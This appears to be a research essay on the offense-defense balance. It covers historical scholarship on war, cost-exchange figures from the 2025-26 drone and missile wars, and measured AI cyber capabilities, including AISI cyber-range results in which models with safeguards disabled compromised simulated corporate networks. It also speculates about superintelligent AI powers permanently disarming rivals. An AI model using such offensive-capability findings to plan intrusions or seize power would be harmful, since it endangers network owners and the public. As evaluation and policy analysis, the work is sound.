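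Losses from cyberattacks have a similar problem as a measure of the balance, because people put valuable things online only if they can protect them. In the Second World War, experts fought over ciphers such as Enigma, and the outcome was in doubt. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as anybody knows, no government can break directly. This was a large shift toward defense, and online commerce depends on it. But the share of online wealth that attackers steal or destroy may not reflect the shift, because much less wealth would be online without it.

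The chart's logarithmic scale also makes the swings look small. The rate moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so the worst years are about a hundred times as deadly as the quietest. *Thoughts* adds that the peaks have risen, with rates above 100 per 100,000 absent before 1600 and then appearing several times a century. Weapons might not be the cause, since more countries may be fighting at the same time. One reader replied that the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world's rate, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

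Such a chart could also never show a final defeat of humanity, because nobody would be left to draw it. The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, makes this point about nuclear war and adds that the chart records only what people chose to do. In gwern's view, governments could have cheaply built multi-gigaton bombs or bombs designed to spread lasting radioactive contamination, but they had no sane use for them, and perhaps fewer than ten governments ever had the choice. Past death rates are therefore weak evidence of what an AI power with different aims could do.

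Many individual states have been permanently defeated. Van Evera describes how China went from about two hundred states in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth century and one by 221 BCE, when Qin completed a nine-year conquest of the others. A later return to the normal balance would have meant little to the conquered states. As *Thoughts* argues, a temporary advantage is enough if the winner uses it to disarm everyone else permanently.

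### Two scholars, opposite scores

Van Evera also scored the balance among Europe's great powers over two centuries. He considered military factors, such as technology, doctrine and where forces are deployed, and diplomatic factors, such as whether allies and strong neutrals would help a victim. He scored leaders' beliefs separately. All the scores are his own estimates, and he weighted each factor roughly as standard histories do.

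| Period | Military factors favored | Overall balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
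| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In these scores, war correlates more closely with the balance leaders perceived than with the actual balance, mainly because of the period 1890–1918. The military column shows that the balance can shift without a new weapon. Revolutionary France's mass armies had strengthened offense. Defense regained the advantage after 1815, when Europe's conservative governments abandoned mass armies because such armies required and encouraged popular government.

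In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) judges the balance by how wars went. He considers defense strong when roughly equal opponents fight long wars of attrition, and offense strong when they fight short wars with decisive battles. By this test, defense was favored in 1648–1789 and offense in 1815–1914. Yet wars were more frequent and, on average, bloodier in the earlier period, which is the opposite of what offense-defense theory predicts. Fearon's explanation is that leaders are more cautious when war carries a greater risk of total defeat. When defense is strong, they can fight at the edges of their territory without endangering their hold on power.

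Van Evera finds that defense had the advantage for most of the century before 1914, while Fearon finds that offense did. They disagree partly because Van Evera includes diplomacy in the balance. Fearon objects that the claim that war is rare when states act to prevent it is close to a tautology. Under Fearon's test, Prussia's quick victories in 1866 and 1870 would count as evidence of strong offense, whereas Van Evera attributes the opportunity for them largely to other powers standing aside. Since two scholars can reach opposite conclusions about the same century, the record is too ambiguous to support projecting a trend to future weapons.

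One episode in Van Evera's history resembles OD-scaling. In the 1790s, mass armies were large enough to sweep past border forts and leave only a small part of their force to besiege them. By the First World War, armies had grown so large that they covered the whole western front, and attackers could not go around them. Greater size helped attackers at first and defenders later, as in the invasion model. But rifles, machine guns and railroads arrived over the same period, so size was not the only cause of the shift.

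### The misjudgment of 1914

Between 1892 and 1913, every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine, just as new weapons were making defense much stronger. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that belief in the advantage of attacking was a principal cause of the First World War. New firearms had served defenders well in four wars between 1861 and 1905 (the US Civil War, the Boer War, and Russia's wars with Turkey and Japan), but Europeans largely overlooked this evidence.

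The French commander Ferdinand Foch wrongly concluded that better firearms favor the attacker, based on what he called a mathematical demonstration. If 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire one round a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more rounds. If everyone fires ten rounds a minute, the difference grows to 10,000, but the ratio is still two to one. Under Lanchester's square law, with equally effective soldiers, the attackers win with about 1,732 men left at either rate, and faster fire only ends the battle sooner. Real defenders fired from trenches at men crossing open ground, so faster fire helped the defenders far more.

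The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi argued that larger armies would favor offense, because defensive measures take longer to carry out when there are more men to move. The opposite happened on the western front. Other officers expected high morale to overcome machine guns.

Van Evera judges that leaders have usually overestimated offense. But in the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated what German armored forces could do, which made German expansion seem less frightening and weakened their will to unite against it.

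Superintelligent planners would presumably not repeat Foch's arithmetic, but they might have less evidence than he did. Europe's generals could study four recent wars fought with similar weapons, while AI powers that developed new weapons quickly might never have seen them used in a real war.

### How much the weapons themselves decide

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tests the theory on railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. He concludes that technology occasionally favors one side, but that beliefs about a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war, which contradicts Van Evera's main finding. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *War and the Engineers*, Lieber's book on the subject, he tests the predictions that inventions that add mobility help attackers and those that add firepower help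 defenders. Lieber finds that states also used mobility for defense, and that they could overcome firepower by taking cover or, with nuclear weapons, through brinkmanship. Van Evera partly agrees about mobility. He argues that railroads helped defenders in the First World War because defenders could rush troops to the point of attack, while invaders found wrecked track or a different gauge.

The reviewer, Damon Coletta, objects that Lieber considers equipment apart from doctrine because Lieber assumes powerful armies soon learn to use new weapons well. Germany spent years between the world wars reorganizing and experimenting, and other countries did not keep up.

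Fearon distinguishes the offense-defense balance from one side's lead in using a technology. Germany worked out how to use tanks before its opponents did, which made Germany stronger but did not necessarily make attack easier in general. Fearon uses this distinction to explain why tanks are usually thought to have made offense dominant in the 1930s, while analysts judged that defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, even though both had many tanks. If every army had used tanks equally well in the 1930s, that decade might also count as a period of strong defense.

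The military history blog acoup, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, cites Stephen Biddle's observation that First World War bombardments approaching the explosive yield of nuclear weapons failed to drive entrenched infantry from their positions. The blog's own view is that modern armies survive heavy firepower by hiding and by moving soon after they reveal themselves, and that fixed defenses no longer hold. The war in Ukraine has cast doubt on the claim about fixed defenses.

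Two technologically mature powers would presumably both know the best way to use their weapons, so victories like Germany's in 1940 should be rarer. Even then, the technology might not determine whether offense or defense has the advantage. Fearon notes that for some technologies, the best response may be to match the other side's deployment, whether offensive or defensive. The same weapons could then produce a dangerous standoff or a stable one.

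### Past reversals and a final balance

Van Evera's longer history of European warfare is a series of reversals. Fortresses gave defenders the advantage in the late Middle Ages, cannon took it away, and new fortifications restored it in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Mass armies, machine guns and armored forces then moved it back and forth. Most of these advantages ended because of a new invention, which could not happen at maturity. The last shift could therefore be permanent, apart from changes in numbers, organization and deployment, but we cannot tell from the earlier shifts which side it will favor.

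Nuclear weapons also show how large a single change can be. Van Evera thinks they gave defenders an even larger advantage against conquest than machine guns and trenches did in 1914. Lieber and Daryl Press, whose book is reviewed in Providence's *Solving the Nuclear Puzzle*, reply that rivalries and arms races continued much as before. Their objection concerns how states behave, not how much the weapons can destroy. No one could have predicted that jump in destructive power from the death rates between 1400 and 1939, and the rates since then do not show it either. Research by superintelligent AI might produce several jumps of that size, or none.

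The balance also depends on how quickly defenders can respond to a new weapon. In the past, they often had years or decades. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that people usually make technologies safer by deploying early versions and learning from the results, which they can hardly do when a single failure might be catastrophic. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay adds that if attack and defense both speed up, but some step in the defense still takes a fixed time, the attacker benefits. AI could remove one such step, human approval, but manufacturing and moving the countermeasures would still take time.

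Most of this scholarship concerns roughly matched states that could copy one another's weapons. If one AI power gained a large lead before the others reached maturity, the many conquests of weaker societies by stronger ones would be closer precedents.

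## Drones, interceptors and lasers in recent wars

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, defenders shot down most of the drones and missiles launched at them, but they often paid far more for each interception than the attacker had paid for the weapon. Unlike most earlier wars, these have almost daily counts of weapons launched and stopped, along with prices for the weapons and for intercepting them.

Most of the figures come from two campaigns. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and infrastructure with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies to its target and explodes. Russia increasingly uses a faster, jet-powered version. Iran fired missiles at Israel in June 2025, and fired missiles and drones across the region after the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28, 2026.

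In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its partners intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to testimony by the American commander cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026). *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the coalition stopped up to 90 percent of the weapons aimed at US bases. The United Arab Emirates claimed to have intercepted 94 percent of 1,475 drones and 92 percent of 270 missiles over 11 days, according to The Filipino Times' *UAE says air defenses intercept majority of Iranian missiles and drones* (2026).

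Ukraine stops a smaller share. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that, by the military's count, Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds that month, or 75 percent. It stopped 89 percent of the ordinary ones but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. Russia's defenders face even larger numbers. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a Russian newspaper's tally of defense ministry claims, counts more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down in the first eleven months of 2026, including 1,441 in one night. The tally doesn't include the number Ukraine launched, so it gives no interception rate.

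Nearly all these counts come from the defending side, which has reasons to exaggerate, and they leave out any drone that nobody detected.

### What an interception costs

An Iranian drone costs about $30,000, according to an Israeli analyst in Fox News' *More than 90% of Iranian missiles intercepted*. The Patriot interceptor, the missile-defense weapon that US forces seem to have used most, costs over $4 million, as Hindustan Times' *America's arsenal laid bare by Iran war* reports from the New York Times. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker pays for a weapon divided by what the defender pays to stop it. For one Patriot against one drone, it is

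$30,000 / $4,000,000 = 0.0075, or about 1:133

If the defender fires two Patriots, the ratio is 1:267. The number of interceptors per target varies considerably. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* cites reports of 361 interceptors fired against 339 Iranian missiles in June 2025. US forces fired 30 Patriots to stop 13 missiles during Iran's pre-announced attack on al-Udeid air base. They averaged two interceptors per missile in 2024–25 against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea.

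The ratio for a whole campaign is less extreme, because many of the targets were missiles and defenders also used cheaper weapons against drones. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that replacing the missile-defense interceptors US forces used through August 1 would cost $13.1 billion. CSIS assumes that US forces made 40 to 60 percent of the interceptions. At the midpoint, they made 3,750 of the 7,500 reported interceptions, at an average cost of about $3.5 million each. The Fox News analyst says an Iranian ballistic missile may cost "a few hundred thousand dollars." At $300,000 per missile, and with the same mix of drones and missiles as in the total, those 3,750 weapons would have cost Iran about $315 million, for a ratio of roughly 1:42. This is approximate, partly because the count of interceptions stops in May.

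*Over $30 billion in a month*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN of a report from the British research institute RUSI, likewise says that each interception cost tens of times more than the weapon it stopped. It also claims that the coalition spent $26 billion in 16 days to intercept cheap drones. That figure is unsuitable for a cost-exchange ratio because it appears to include Tomahawk cruise missiles and bombs that the coalition used to attack Iran.

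### Why the ratio did not decide the war

A defender that fires a $4 million Patriot interceptor at a $30,000 drone may be spending its money well. CSIS examined 122 damaged structures at US bases and estimated $2.2–5.1 billion in damage, or about $18–42 million per structure. If a Patriot always hits, firing one is worthwhile when the drone's chance of destroying such a building exceeds 10 to 22 percent, depending on the damage estimate. The attacker can lower that chance by mixing in decoys, as Russia does in Ukraine, because a defender that cannot tell decoys from real weapons has to spend as much to stop either.

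The price of an interceptor also understates its value when a replacement takes years to arrive. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the US inventory of Patriot interceptors at about 2,000 before the war. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that fewer than 1,000 remained by July 2026, along with about 250 interceptors for THAAD, which stops missiles at higher altitudes. US officials later estimated that their forces had used about 1,700 Patriots. Hindustan Times reports that roughly 600 were produced in 2025, so replacing those used would take nearly three years at that rate. CBO expects that replacing certain interceptors will take at least five years, even with faster production. The size of the stockpile could matter more than the cost of refilling it to a country that may have to fight another war in that time.

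Striking Iran also helped defend against its missiles and drones. CSIS reports that Iran's missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent after about the first five days of fighting, during a campaign in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets. Iran may also have been saving weapons. UNN reports that it still launched an average of 33 missiles and 94 drones a day from the fifth day on. Whatever caused the decline, the coalition might have run out of interceptors if it had not also struck Iran.

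Destroying Iran's air defenses also made the coalition's attacks cheaper. At first the coalition relied on long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk, which CSIS prices at $2.6 million. Once its aircraft could fly safely over Iran, it used guided bombs that carry the same 1,000-pound payload for about $100,000. The cost of delivering each payload fell by a factor of about 26 within a week, with no new technology. Iran's air defenses had therefore made attacks more expensive even when they shot nothing down.

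The weapons that got through caused $4.0–9.4 billion in damage to US bases, but CSIS finds little evidence that they materially restricted US operations. Evacuating some people and putting others under cover helped. The United States could also afford a cost ratio of 1:42 because it is far richer than Iran. Between two AI powers with equal budgets, a defender that had to shoot down every weapon at that ratio would soon lose.

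### Cheap strikes and dangerous advances

Small drones have made it much cheaper to destroy a tank or bunker. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes soldiers in Ukraine using live video to steer explosive drones into targets. In October 2026, Ukraine neutralized more than 43,000 short-range tactical drones, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026). That is about 1,400 a day, not counting the drones that reached a target.

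The same drones make it dangerous to mass forces for an advance. Defenders can stay dispersed and under cover, while attackers have to gather vehicles and soldiers and move them across open ground. The claim that drones favor offense is therefore much stronger if offense means destroying things than if it means taking territory.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, drones could favor either side, depending on whether they do more to break up attacks or to clear defended positions. In the example with 10 points, a defending force of 5 was enough to stop any attack. If drones make large concentrations so vulnerable that only half as many attackers can usefully fight at each point, a force of 2.5 is enough, so a smaller army can hold the whole front. But attackers can also use drones to kill defenders in their positions. If this also reduces the advantage needed to break through from 2:1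 to 1:1, the defender again needs a force of 5.

The front in Ukraine moved slowly from 2023 through 2025 while both armies used more and more drones, which suggests that the first effect was stronger. This evidence is weak because mines, artillery and shortages of soldiers also slowed advances.

A defense that relies on one weakness in attacking drones can stop working as soon as the attacker removes that weakness. Jamming a drone's radio link can make it hover or fly home, but CBO notes that Ukraine and Russia now control some drones through thin fiber-optic cables or program them to navigate on their own. Jamming the radio link does not affect these drones.

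### Interceptor drones and lasers

CBO concludes that no single system gives full protection against small drones. It priced a layered defense, with radars, jammers and interceptors, for a military base five miles on each side. Each base would cost $74 million to equip and $5 million a year to support, so 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year. An attacker could use gap exploitation by spending $74 million on about 2,500 drones, at $30,000 each, and sending them all to one base.

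Interceptor drones are the most direct way to improve the cost-exchange ratio. They loiter near a defended area and ram incoming drones, and operators can redirect them after launch. They need no explosive warhead or rocket motor. Ukraine uses drone crews alongside fighter aircraft, missiles, jammers and mobile gun teams, but its published totals do not separate their results. An interceptor drone that cost $10,000 and hit half the time would cost $20,000 per interception, a ratio of 3:2 in the defender's favor against a $30,000 drone. Faster attacking drones would probably require faster and more expensive interceptors, which may be one reason Russia is switching to jet-powered drones.

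High-energy lasers would make each shot cheaper still. CBO estimates that a 50-kilowatt laser needs about 150 kilowatts of input power and must stay aimed at a small drone for tens of seconds. A 20-second shot would use about 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing roughly ten cents, but the laser itself would be expensive. When CBO wrote, US lasers were still in development, while Israel had recently said it had an operational one.

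The time a laser needs to destroy each drone limits it more than the cost of a shot does. CBO estimates that radar can detect small drones at about six miles. If a laser could begin firing at that distance, which is a generous assumption, drones flying at 120 miles per hour would reach it in three minutes. At 20 seconds per drone, it could destroy nine from a group, or only three if they flew at 360 miles per hour. A more powerful laser would need less time for each drone, and additional lasers could share the work. Rain, fog and smoke scatter and absorb the beam, and an attacker might wait for bad weather. A missed shot could also blind people or damage satellites.

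### Defending a continent from space

Golden Dome, the missile defense that President Trump ordered for the United States in January 2025, would include interceptors on satellites. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system with the capabilities in his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion over the next decade. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports that the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, calls estimates like CBO's false because they are for a different system from the one he is building. David Mosher of CBO agrees that he doesn't know the current plan and says his office based its estimate on the order. Both figures could therefore be right, but for different systems. Without the satellite interceptors, CBO's version would cost $448 billion, according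 to Defense One (2026), but it would not meet the order's objectives.

Interceptor satellites are expensive mainly because of their orbits. They must fly low to reach an intercontinental missile during the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, and only those near the launch site can reach it in time. Because the satellites move constantly, most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports CBO's estimate that engaging 10 missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 per missile. At $22 million each, the first set would cost about $17 billion per missile engaged. Drag in low orbit also limits each satellite to about five years of service, so replacements would cost about $34 billion a year.

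As in the invasion model, the attacker gains by concentrating its attack. If the attacker launched 20 missiles from the same area instead of 10, it would need only 10 more missiles, but the defender would need about twice as many satellites to engage them. The defender's disadvantage is smaller if the launch sites are far apart, because different satellites can then engage different missiles.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* says that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. It also quotes the Congressional Budget Office's judgment that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

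### Whether any defense approaches saturation

Military writers use "saturation" to mean that an attack overwhelms a defense, which is the opposite of defensive saturation. If larger raids overwhelmed the defense, it would stop a smaller share of the drones. If both sides grew and the defender approached defensive saturation, fewer drones would eventually get through.

Official figures from the first days of Iran's attack on the Emirates offer a small test. They come from WAM's *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026), Business Today's *US Israel Iran War* (2026) and The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran's Retaliation Began*. For comparison, UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026) and *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026) cover two night raids on Ukraine in late November.

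| Attack | Drones | Known to be jet-powered | Share stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, through March 1 | 209 | None reported | 93% | 14 |
| Emirates, next reporting period | 332 | None reported | 94% | 21 |
| Emirates, March 4 | 129 | None reported | 94% | 8 |
| Ukraine, November 21–22 | 186 | 72 | 87% | 25 |
| Ukraine, November 28–29 | 140 | 93 | 72% | 39 |

Defenses in the Emirates stopped about the same share of each attack, so the number of weapons that got through rose and fell with the size of the attack. The missile formula predicts this when each incoming weapon meets the same number of interceptors. There is no sign that larger attacks overwhelmed the defenses, or that the defenses were close to covering every route. However, the attacks covered a narrow range of sizes, with the largest less than three times the size of the smallest.

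In Ukraine, the smaller of the two Russian raids was more successful. It included more jet-powered drones, and Ukraine stopped 59 percent of these, compared with 78 percent a week earlier. For the other drones, the share rose from 92 to 98 percent. Both counts are preliminary because some drones were still in the air, but the monthly figures also show that jet-powered drones are harder to stop. UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* puts the share of jet-powered drones stopped in the week of November 22–28 at 77.4 percent, up from 66 percent in October. Ukraine may be adapting, but a few weeks of data can't establish a trend.

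If so, the type of drone currently matters more in Ukraine than the number. These wars are therefore better evidence about the period before technological maturity, when each side is still countering the other's inventions, than about a contest between final designs.

The recent wars also involved conventional warheads, so defenders could survive a fraction of weapons getting through that would be disastrous with nuclear ones. A 94 percent interception rate lets through about 88 of the 1,475 drones sent against the Emirates. To expect fewer than one to get through, a defender would have to stop more than 99.93 percent. It would need five interceptors per drone, or 7,375 in total, if each worked 80 percent of the time and failed independently of the others. Cheap interceptors could make that affordable, but five per drone would be enough only if the failures really were independent.

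The AI in these wars was also far from superintelligent. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe Ukrainian military models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on modest hardware. Weapon prices also reflected production in human-run factories. A Patriot interceptor costs over $4 million partly because it is complex and only a few hundred are made each year, and automated mass production might greatly reduce that price. An interceptor drone doesn't need much more material than the drone it stops, so at maturity the two could cost about the same. Cheaper manufacturing would help much less with interceptors in orbit if it reduced the cost of missiles by the same factor, because most of the satellites would still be in the wrong place when a missile was launched.

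## Measured effects of AI on cyber attack and defense

During 2026, AI systems became much better at attacking simulated computer networks, and they found flaws in real software far faster than people fixed them. AI was a small part of most weapons in the recent drone wars, but it can do much of the skilled work in cyber operations. The conditions measured here are therefore closer to a contest between AI powers than those wars were, although people still built and ran the networks.

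### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

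The models started with access to the network and could process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

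The tasks test separate skills in self-contained setups. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for each task so that it can compare models over time, but this limit understates what the models can do. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, but the longest tasks provide weaker evidence for it. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

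In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the median times were 42.6 and 15.4 hours respectively.

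The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The ratio of $168 to the cost of that work would not measure the offense-defense balance, because the $168 leaves out the cost of developing the model, and a real company's defenses would protect it against many attacks.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his caution that the test is not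 evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test also does not measure how an attacking model would do against an equally capable defending model, which matters most for AI powers.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw usually protects people only after someone writes a fix and the affected machines install it. AI has sped up these three steps by very different amounts.

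The best controlled test of finding and fixing software flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems in the final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

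The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for securing important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Outside of competitions, people have to check the flaws that AI finds and maintain the software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent as real. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, and had patched 629 flaws, or 12 percent of those reported and under 2 percent of the candidates. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits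 how many flaws it can report.

The candidates may be less dangerous than they first appear. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of the same flaws that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, while its detailed ledger showed only 202.

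The backlog is growing even by the dashboard's own figures. Between Garrity's September check and November 2, the dashboard added 11,813 candidates and 208 patches, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch. Many of the newest candidates will have had little time to reach a maintainer, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Organizations were already slow to install fixes before AI increased the number of flaws discovered. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of an annual report on data breaches, says that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. For the newest threats, the NCSC advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours.

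### More patches without a surge in attacks

According to the research organization Epoch AI, 21 major software companies and projects disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that observers had not seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks by September.

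VulnCheck's data show a similar gap. The number of disclosed flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10 percent (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general.

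This does not show that defenders are winning. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is disclosed. The median delay before a known exploitation also fell from 120 days to 80, and Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that attackers turned flaws into working attacks faster in the second quarter. Even before AI, attackers may have had more flaws than they could use, in which case finding more would not immediately lead to more attacks. By December, The Jakarta Post had reported separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

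### Why defenders cannot use AI as freely

The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September 2026 that organizations cannot give AI as much freedom to defend them as attackers give it to attack. Automated systems do well with clear signals, and an attacker gets one when an attack works. A defender often has no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may only waste the attacker's time, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for the result. The NCSC suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports, and judging further automation partly by how predictable and reversible its effects are. It is also building Cyber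 Shield, an AI defense for government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says making such systems safe enough to act on their own is still an unsolved problem.

His argument explains why defenders are slower to benefit from the same model, but not how large their disadvantage is. Some defensive work also has clear signals of success. A program can test whether a patch stops a known attack and whether the software still passes its other tests, which may be why AI did so well in DARPA's competition.

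### Leading and trailing organizations

The largest technology companies can use AI for defense soon after it becomes available. Google, for example, used it to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed the flaw before the affected version was released. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that most organizations are far behind these companies. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

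Murphy and Stone think that neglecting security has often been a reasonable risk. Attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce, so most weak targets were not worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000, for an expected return of $2,000. If the skilled labor costs $5,000, the attacker will leave the company alone, however poor its defenses. If AI can do the work for $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, and so do attacks on thousands of similar companies.

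Companies that are slow to install fixes can end up worse off when others find more software flaws. Publishing a fix tells attackers that the flaw exists, and AI helps them turn that information into an attack sooner. A company that waits six weeks to install the fix may therefore be in more danger than before, although one that installs it the same day is safer.

Organizations have some warning before the cyber capabilities of leading closed models reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Four months is longer than the 43 days it typically takes to install a fix, but the extra time does not help if the maintainers have not yet written one.

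### Forty-four effects and no single answer

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 claims about its character. Lohn considered how AI might affect each one and identified 44 likely effects. Some help attackers and others help defenders, and he found no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole. He calls the individual assessments preliminary.

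Measuring investment is also difficult. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by six orders of magnitude, so nobody can yet calculate a reliable ratio of attackers' to defenders' costs.

CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, summarizes what appears to be the same study and gives conditions under which defenders would gain more from AI. AI would have to do defensive tasks reliably, and defenders would have to keep up with faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their control over the network to delay and obstruct attackers. The 2026 figures suggest that defenders are not yet keeping up with the discovery of flaws, at least for open-source software.

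### Whether the data show a turn toward defense

In the vulnerability model, the balance starts to shift toward defense once each side has found about half of the flaws. Testing this requires knowing the total number of flaws, which is almost never possible in real software. In DARPA's final, the number of planted flaws was known.

If an attacker found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities, as the teams did together, and its discoveries were independent of the defender's, the number it could still use would depend on which stage of defense is counted.

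| What the defender has done | Flaws dealt with | Flaws the attacker could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 54 | 7.7 |
| Written a patch | 43 | 17.1 |
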